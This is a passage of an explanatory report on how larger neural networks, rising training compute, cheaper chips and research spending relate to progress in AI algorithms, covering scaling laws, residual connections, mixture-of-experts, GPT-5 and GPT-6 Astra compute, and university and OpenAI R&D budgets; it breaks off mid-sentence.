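# Larger neural networks, research spending and the pace of progress in AI algorithms

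## What it means for a neural network, or an algorithm, to improve

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They underlie chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. Over the past 15 years or so, the networks have grown, universities and companies have spent more on research, and the algorithms (the networks' designs and training methods) have improved, so they now need less computing to get the same result. Researchers disagree about how much the larger networks and higher spending explain the improvement in algorithms.

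Jack Clark, a technology journalist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Why AI development is going to get even faster* (April 2016) that the field would speed up. The post lists the usual reasons: more money, interest from very large companies, faster computers, and cheap, plentiful data. But Clark expected the next push to come from specialists in robotics, genomics and control theory who were taking up neural networks, some of whom were bringing methods of their own. Risto Miikkulainen, who works on evolutionary computing, was trying to evolve more efficient networks.

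By December 2016, Clark was asking in *Issue 21* of the newsletter Import AI when the pace of AI progress would slow. Clark pointed to chips and drugs, where companies invest ever more in research but breakthroughs still become rarer. AI might have been at the start of a similar curve of diminishing returns or near its end. Nobody knew how large the space of problems was, and Clark asked readers for ideas on how to assess progress. Progress did not slow, and there are now ways to assess it, which rely on a fairly small vocabulary.

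### Layers, parameters and loss

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and sends the output to the next layer. Depth is the number of layers. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs are close to the right answers.

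Two designs matter most for language. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A token is a word or part of a word. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, takes in all the tokens of a passage together and computes how relevant each is to the others. Nearly all large language models are now transformers.

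A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a test text, so a lower loss is better. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and at a loss of 2, about 14%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a network with 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By convention,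 training compute covers only the final training run and excludes experiment compute, the computing power that a lab uses to test ideas beforehand.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large, general collection of text or other data. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

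Loss is convenient for researchers but doesn't directly measure what users want, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of capability. The 2019 model GPT-2 would get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fitting a single capability number to each of 179 models and a difficulty number to each of 38 benchmarks. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

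A single number for overall capability leaves out how a model's strengths vary between tasks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

### The scaling curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

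loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much, if the curve held that far. The loss follows a similar curve as parameters increase, and doubling them multiplies it by 0.95. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the result as a drop in loss of only a few per cent for each doubling of model size or data.

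Other parts of the 2020 work have not lasted as well. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They also used a different formula, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took as their starting point:

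loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the network's finite size, and the third is the error from finite data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

### Moving the curve to the left

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab reaches a loss of 3.00 with one unit of compute. The middle column below shows the losses calculated from the exponent of 0.05, and the right-hand column shows the losses for an algorithm that needs a third of the compute.

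| Training compute | Loss, old algorithm | Loss, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| 12 | 2.65 | 2.51 |

The new algorithm reaches 2.84 with one unit of compute instead of the old one's three, and 2.65 with four units instead of twelve. This moves the whole curve to the left on a graph with compute along the bottom. Algorithmic progress is that leftward shift, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The usual definition includes gains from better data, which is why "software progress" is the preferred name in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter.

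The size of the shift for a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model as well as possible with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the innovation added, again with compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the improved performance without the innovation.
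4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to keep up, the gain is 5.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. A lab that uses 4 times the compute with algorithms 3 times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute. In the table, its loss falls from 3.00 to 2.65, the same loss the old algorithm would reach with 12 units of compute. The threefold gain can combine improvements in how parameters and data are used. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so an innovation that makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth one and a half would also give a factor of 3. In 2024, Ho and colleagues built this idea into the scaling law with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow each year even when the real quantities stay the same.

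Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, made an early attempt to combine the two factors in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on image recognition, which gave 7.5 million. To interpret this number, they imagined scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data, plus some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called this part of their paper speculative because it used one image task to represent the whole field.

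A compute-equivalent gain is specific to a task. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, a method for training a model on human examples and preferences, and found a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. The calculation also leaves out the cost of using the model after training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive.

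The gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply when the improvements are combined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a set of changes one at a time on small language models, starting from an LSTM. Multiplying the separate results implied a 21.7-fold gain, but making the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. An estimate of effective compute that multiplies published improvements together will therefore probably be too high.

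*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses how the choice of yardstick affects estimates of progress. For image recognition, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy. The estimate can also depend on whether one asks how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or how much less the algorithms of 2024 would need to match those of 2020. In the table both answers are a factor of 3, because the new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. If that proportion changes with the size of the run, the two answers differ.

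### Bigger, faster and better

A bigger network, a faster network and a better algorithm are different things, though people often confuse them. A bigger network has more parameters. It usually performs better but costs more to train, and if the algorithm stays the same, so does the performance a lab can get for a given training budget.

A network can be larger without being deeper. A transformer's parameter count is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, or about 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with a network of only 6 layers and a width of 4,288. After a correction for the small difference in parameter count, the shallow network's loss was within 3% of GPT-2's. Over a wide range of shapes, loss depended much more on the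 total number of parameters than on depth or width.

A faster network takes less time or arithmetic to process an input, but it need not take less compute to train. Hernandez and Brown compared GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, with AlexNet, from 2012. GoogLeNet was slower in the sense that it needed about 2.6 times as much arithmetic for each pass through the training images. But it reached AlexNet's accuracy in one eleventh as many passes, which cut the total training compute by a factor of 4.3 and made it the better algorithm by the definition used here.

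Speed and cost can improve for reasons that have little to do with algorithms. In a public contest called DawnBench, entrants cut the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The arithmetic needed for that accuracy fell only tenfold, over about four years. The price also fell because chips improved, cloud computing got cheaper and entrants used each chip more fully. Counting FLOP excludes these factors, which is a good reason to use it to measure progress in algorithms.

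### Efficiency and new capabilities

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a more efficient algorithm can be read in two ways. Their equation is

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Raise b and a lab can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. With their average value for k, a threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 0.18 points, roughly a sixth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. (The value of k is shaky. It comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the families disagree.)

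Efficiency and capability are equivalent in theory, but in practice a gain in efficiency and a new capability are different achievements. For example, Epoch AI points out that distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, reduces the compute needed to reach capabilities the larger model already has, but does not let a lab that has already trained at its largest scale go beyond them. Most measurements are similarly limited to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached.

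Hernandez and Brown thought that this measure misses the larger part of progress. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and their measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress needed to get there. They imagined scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. That could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. Such gains are hard to count because nobody ran the experiment or would have. If the comparison goes back far enough, the baseline is brute-force search, and the factor is astronomical and means very little. For these cases, they suggested looking at the whole scaling curve instead of a single ratio, but it may be impossible to draw one for a capability that older methods never came near.

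### Why the curve moves

There are three main explanations of why algorithms improve. The research explanation is that more researchers, money and experiments produce more innovations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* takes this furthest, arguing that software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster with hardware held constant. The scale explanation is that most of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues offer experimental evidence for this. The data explanation is that most of the gain comes from training data that labs have filtered, chosen or generated to suit the tasks they care about. Epoch AI considers the researcher Beren Millidge the best advocate of this explanation.

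## How much deeper, larger and faster neural networks have become

Neural networks became much deeper between 2012 and 2015, and then depth more or less levelled off. Since then growth has come from more parameters, more training data and, above all, more training compute, which rises four- or fivefold every year.

### Depth since 2012

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current AI boom, had 8 layers with learned parameters. In 2015, Microsoft Research's ResNet had 152. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 96 in 2020, and most large language models since then have had fewer. In the table, active parameters are those a network uses for any single input.

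| Model | Year | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 million | all |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60 million | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 175 billion | all |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 126 | 405 billion | all |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 94 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | about 80 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
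| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 61 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 are among the deeper well-documented open models of their years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish layer counts for their best models. Layer counts are also not strictly comparable, because a transformer layer contains several matrix multiplications and an AlexNet layer contains only one.

Even so, depth and size have not always increased together. ResNet-152 was 19 times as deep as AlexNet with about the same number of parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but about two thirds as many layers. GLM-5 has twice the parameters of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, but Z.ai cut the number of layers from 92 to about 80 to reduce the traffic between chips.

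Adding layers still improves performance in some areas of AI. Networks that learn to control simulated robots by trial and error usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers, which were still tiny compared with language models, and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task.

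### Why very deep networks failed to train

Training works backwards from the error. The program computes how the last layer's parameters should change, then passes a correction signal to the layer before, and so on to the first. Each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is typically 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If the factor is typically 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold over the same distance, and training becomes unstable.

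By 2015 researchers had largely solved this for networks of a few dozen layers by choosing the parameters' starting values more carefully and using batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range. But Kaiming He and colleagues, who built ResNet, described another problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). On a set of small images, an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20. The deeper network also did worse on the training examples, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones.

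That result is odd because a 56-layer network can do anything a 20-layer network can if the extra 36 layers pass their input on unchanged. So a good solution existed, but training failed to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that shrinking signals were to blame, since they had checked the signals in their networks and found them healthy. They guessed that it is hard to train a stack of ordinary layers to pass its input on unchanged.

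Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is whatever the layers compute. The layers only have to learn the residual, which is the difference between the input and the desired output. To pass the input through unchanged, they only need to push F(x) to zero, which is easy. Adding x also gives the backward signal a direct path around the layers, so it doesn't depend on passing through every one of them.

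Without residual connections, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). Adding them cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0% but left the 18-layer network's at 27.9%. A group of residual networks, some with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer network on the small images of CIFAR-10 without difficulty, but it did worse on new images than their 110-layer network (7.9% error against 6.4%), which they put down to overfitting.

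Nearly every transformer now has residual connections, and researchers still work on them. DeepSeek's V4 models use a variant from *mHC* (Zhenda Xie and colleagues, 2025), which keeps several running sums and mixes them at every layer. Unrestricted mixing brought back the old instability. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the mixing steps together amplified signals as much as 3,000-fold. Xie and colleagues then forced every mixing step to be a weighted average, which cut the amplification to about 1.6-fold.

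### Wider layers, more data and mixture-of-experts

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's shape matters much less than its total size, which removed one reason to add layers. Each additional layer also makes every answer slower, however many chips a lab has, because layers must run one after another. A wider layer is a larger multiplication, which a lab can split between chips that work at the same time.

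Training data has grown faster than width. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion, over a hundred times as many. This growth follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' result that parameters and data should grow together. GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The other big change is in how the parameters are arranged. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and handles a token in four steps:

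1. A small network called the router computes a score for each expert.
2. The layer picks the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

The router and the experts learn together, and the resulting division of labour is often hard to interpret. The experts do not usually correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. The router may also send most tokens to a few experts, so that the others never learn much. Labs therefore add a correction to spread the tokens more evenly.

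DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Training compute depends on these active parameters. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training on 32 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same size would have needed about 3 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as much. The dense model would probably also have been better, so the saving at equal quality is much smaller than 33-fold.

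Mixture-of-experts does not save memory. A lab has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, since any token may need any expert. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, several times what a single AI chip can hold.

A model's size can therefore be measured in at least two ways, and a headline parameter count is less informative than it was in 2020. For closed models, only estimates are available. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, compares xAI's Grok 4 with an open model that has 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer, which would put Grok 4 at almost 3 trillion.

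### Training compute

Training compute, which combines parameters and data in one number, has grown steadily. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 across AI models generally. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

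As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may well have used more. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a site in Texas. OpenAI has not said how many FLOP the run used.

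A lab can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated each trend separately for the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | about a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about a quarter |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. They differ because developers often publish only one of these figures. The number of chips mattered more for the five largest models, accounting for nearly half of the total.

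Longer runs cannot keep contributing forever. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a lab that starts a very long run gets stuck with old ones, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. Suppose a lab wants the best model by a fixed date, and the useful work from each day of training grows at a continuous rate g with the run's start date. The total useful work from a run of length L is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses annual improvements of 3 times for algorithms and 1.35 times for hardware, or about 4 times together. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

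Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would slow from 4.2 times a year to about 2.7. Labs could make up the difference with more chips, by building faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Combined with the 1.4-fold annual growth in the length of training runs since 2020, this gives 4.6-fold annual growth, close to the trend in training compute. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale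 training runs*, expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

But the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. A single run can grow faster than the total supply of computing power only while it uses a small part of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, for all purposes, so the labs can still increase their share, but they can't multiply it by five many more times.

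### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

GPT-5 is one conspicuous exception to the steady trend. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

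GPT-4.5 was the conventional next step. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted in the technical notes *GPT 4.5* that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough. The result was disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and had considered this a disaster.

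Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation. Until 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new post-training methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a lab could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

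Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time. Post-training requires specially prepared data and tasks, as well as many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023, so OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. This explanation is inferred from outside the company, but it fits a wider pattern. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, and the models with the most compute were often not the best.

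Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably still used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5. If a lab uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

Epoch AI predicted in the same essay that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Labs had saved compute by scaling up post-training while it was still very small, and those savings could not last as it grew. On one estimate, labs were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling pre-training.

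The prediction seems to have come true. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not discuss Astra's size or design but said it was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that another 400,000 are on the way, according to Nvidia's chief executive. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements came increasingly from post-training, but that more compute for pre-training still helped.

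It is less clear whether Astra is back on the old trend line. If each chip delivered 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in practice (about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic) and the run lasted 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's. OpenAI has disclosed neither the chips' actual speed nor the length of the run. To keep up fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, a record run in September 2026 would have needed about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for Astra could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is about the size of the gap.

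Training compute no longer grows a hundredfold with each generation, though. At that rate, GPT-6 would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken those 100,000 chips 30 years.

### Cheaper computing

"Faster" can mean that a dollar buys more computing, that training gets more work out of each chip, or that the finished model answers sooner. These have different causes and improve at different rates.

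The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. This is close to the long-run average, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. Engineers achieve this by fitting more transistors on a chip, devoting more of them to the multiplications that neural networks need, and joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

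The amount of computing a dollar buys rises in jumps. It barely rose between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips came to account for most new spending.

Computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year, which explains less than a third of the growth in training compute, if one measures growth in multiplications as above. Higher spending explains most of the rest.

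### Faster training

Training speed depends heavily on how many bits a computer uses for each number. A multiplier for short numbers takes up much less space on the chip than one for long numbers, and short numbers take less time to move. An H100 chip does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

Training with low-precision numbers risks rounding error, because it involves many tiny adjustments that coarse numbers can lose. Labs handle this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. When DeepSeek tested 8-bit training for its V3 model in 2024, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with mostly 4-bit arithmetic. The model scored 62.6% on a broad test of knowledge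 and reasoning, the same as a version trained with 8 bits.

Moving data can take longer than calculating with it. The classic example is attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons fill a table of 67 million numbers, and each layer makes dozens of such tables. Older programs wrote every table to the chip's main memory and read it back.

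FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, divides the table into small tiles that fit in the fast memory next to the processor. It finishes with each tile before starting the next and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. It gives mathematically the same result and made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast. A 2026 version, FlashAttention-4, reaches about 1,600 trillion operations a second on a Blackwell chip, or 71% of the chip's maximum.

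FlashAttention saves labs a great deal of time and money, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress when that progress is measured in FLOP. Across whole training runs, the share of a chip's rated speed that labs use seems to be rising slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had data on only 22 models.

### Faster answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, which take up 49 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second needs about 6 milliseconds to read them, which would limit a single user to about 160 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chip could multiply.

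Engineers raise this limit by storing parameters in fewer bits, by splitting the model over several chips that read at the same time, and by using a small model to predict the next few tokens for the large one to check all at once. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a measured speed of 216 tokens a second for V4 Pro with one user on Nvidia's B300 chips.

Serving one user at a time is expensive, because chips can read a model's parameters once and use them for many users' tokens. With 64 requests at a time on the slightly older B200, each user got only 40 tokens a second and waited 4.25 seconds for the first one instead of 0.35. But together they got about 2,560 tokens a second, 12 times as many as a single user. Companies charge developers for more speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, has a fast mode that is up to twice as fast at twice the price.

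Nvidia's H200 is a good test of how much memory matters, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but larger, faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but its memory is only about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the gain probably comes from the memory's larger capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

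Chip makers have continued in this direction. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses a new index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity doubled about 2.2 times and computing power about 1.4 times, so anyone who tracks only FLOP would miss more than a third of the doublings.

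Long inputs slow models down because ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Epoch AI found that the delay before the first token grows with the square of the input length in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the delay grows almost in proportion to the length.

Users mostly care how long a whole job takes, which also depends on how efficiently the model works. In OpenAI's simulations of office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

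## What universities and companies spend on AI research

Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. It is harder to find out how much of the money pays for research on algorithms, because the biggest figures in the news don't measure this.

### Four kinds of spending

Capital spending is what a company spends on things it will use for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A research and development (R&D) budget covers a year's work on new and better products, including researchers' pay and the rent on the chips they use. The cost of a training run is the price of the computing that produced one finished model. Spending on new algorithms is the part of an R&D budget spent looking for better designs and training methods.

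These sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money two or three times. When Microsoft builds a data centre, it records the cost as capital spending. OpenAI then rents the chips and records the rent on those it uses for research as R&D. If some of those chips train GPT-4.5, the cost of that training run is part of the same rent.

Capital spending is the easiest kind to observe because public companies report it every quarter. They also report R&D budgets, but usually for all their products together. Almost everything outsiders knew about the budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic came from leaks until October 2026, when Anthropic filed accounts ahead of a planned share sale. Outsiders can estimate the cost of a training run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip. Nobody publishes what a lab spends on new algorithms. The lab itself may not know,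 since one experiment can both test a new idea and prepare for the next product.

### Universities

American universities spent $117.7 billion on research in fiscal 2024, 8.1% more than the year before, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). NCSES, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, is part of the US National Science Foundation. Most universities' fiscal year ran from July 2023 to June 2024. The federal government paid for 55% of the research, the universities themselves for 26% and businesses for 5%.

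Half of the money went to health sciences and biology. Spending on computer and information sciences rose 9.4% from the year before to $3.96 billion, or 3.4% of the total.

The survey has no category for AI, so the exact share of the total spent on AI research is unknown. Computer science also includes networks, databases, computer security and other subjects, and some AI researchers work in electrical engineering or statistics departments. Spending on computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics and statistics together came to $9.5 billion, or 8% of the total, which is a rough ceiling for research on AI methods. The real figure must be far lower. If half of computer science spending counted as AI, for example, the figure would be $2 billion, or 1.7% of the total.

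The overall total is fairly reliable. NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025) describes a census of 925 universities and colleges, 95% of which responded. The breakdown by field is less reliable because a university's departments don't always match the survey's categories. The survey also covers only research that has an outside sponsor or its own line in the university's accounts, so it may miss some of the time salaried professors put into their own projects.

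University research spending has risen by 5.7% a year since 2014, or 3.0% after inflation. At the inflation-adjusted rate, it would take about 23 years to double, whereas the compute used for the largest language models doubles about every five months.

Computer science also depends on federal money more than most fields do, which makes it vulnerable to cuts. Federal agencies paid for 66% of its research, and the Department of Defense alone paid for about 30%. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by 57% for fiscal 2026. Congress settled on a far smaller cut in January 2026.

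Universities could not easily replace lost federal money. In *Universities Are the Second‑Largest Funders of Research*, Agarwal points out that they already put $30.2 billion of their own money into research, more than businesses, charities and state governments combined. More than $7 billion of that goes to overheads that no funder reimburses. Agarwal works for an association of research universities, which has an interest in the matter, but the figures for computer science support the argument. If the field lost half its federal money, universities would have to spend two and a half times as much of their own money on it as they do now to make up the loss.

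Official statistics for other regions also don't separate AI from other subjects. Across all subjects, universities spent roughly €80 billion on research in the European Union in 2023 and about 275 billion yuan ($39 billion) in China.

Governments also give academics access to shared computers, and this support does not always appear in university budgets. In the US, agencies and companies have offered researchers free computing since January 2024 through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Germany's JUPITER, one of Europe's largest public machines, has about 24,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 70 times JUPITER's capacity. AI researchers also share JUPITER with other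 users, including climate scientists and physicists.

### OpenAI's research budget

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, 2.5 times as much. In both years it spent more on R&D than it earned in revenue. The figures come from audited accounts leaked to the technology writer Ed Zitron, who reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified them. The leak is still valuable because OpenAI's June 2026 filing for a share sale was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

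The 2024 figure allows a comparison with universities:

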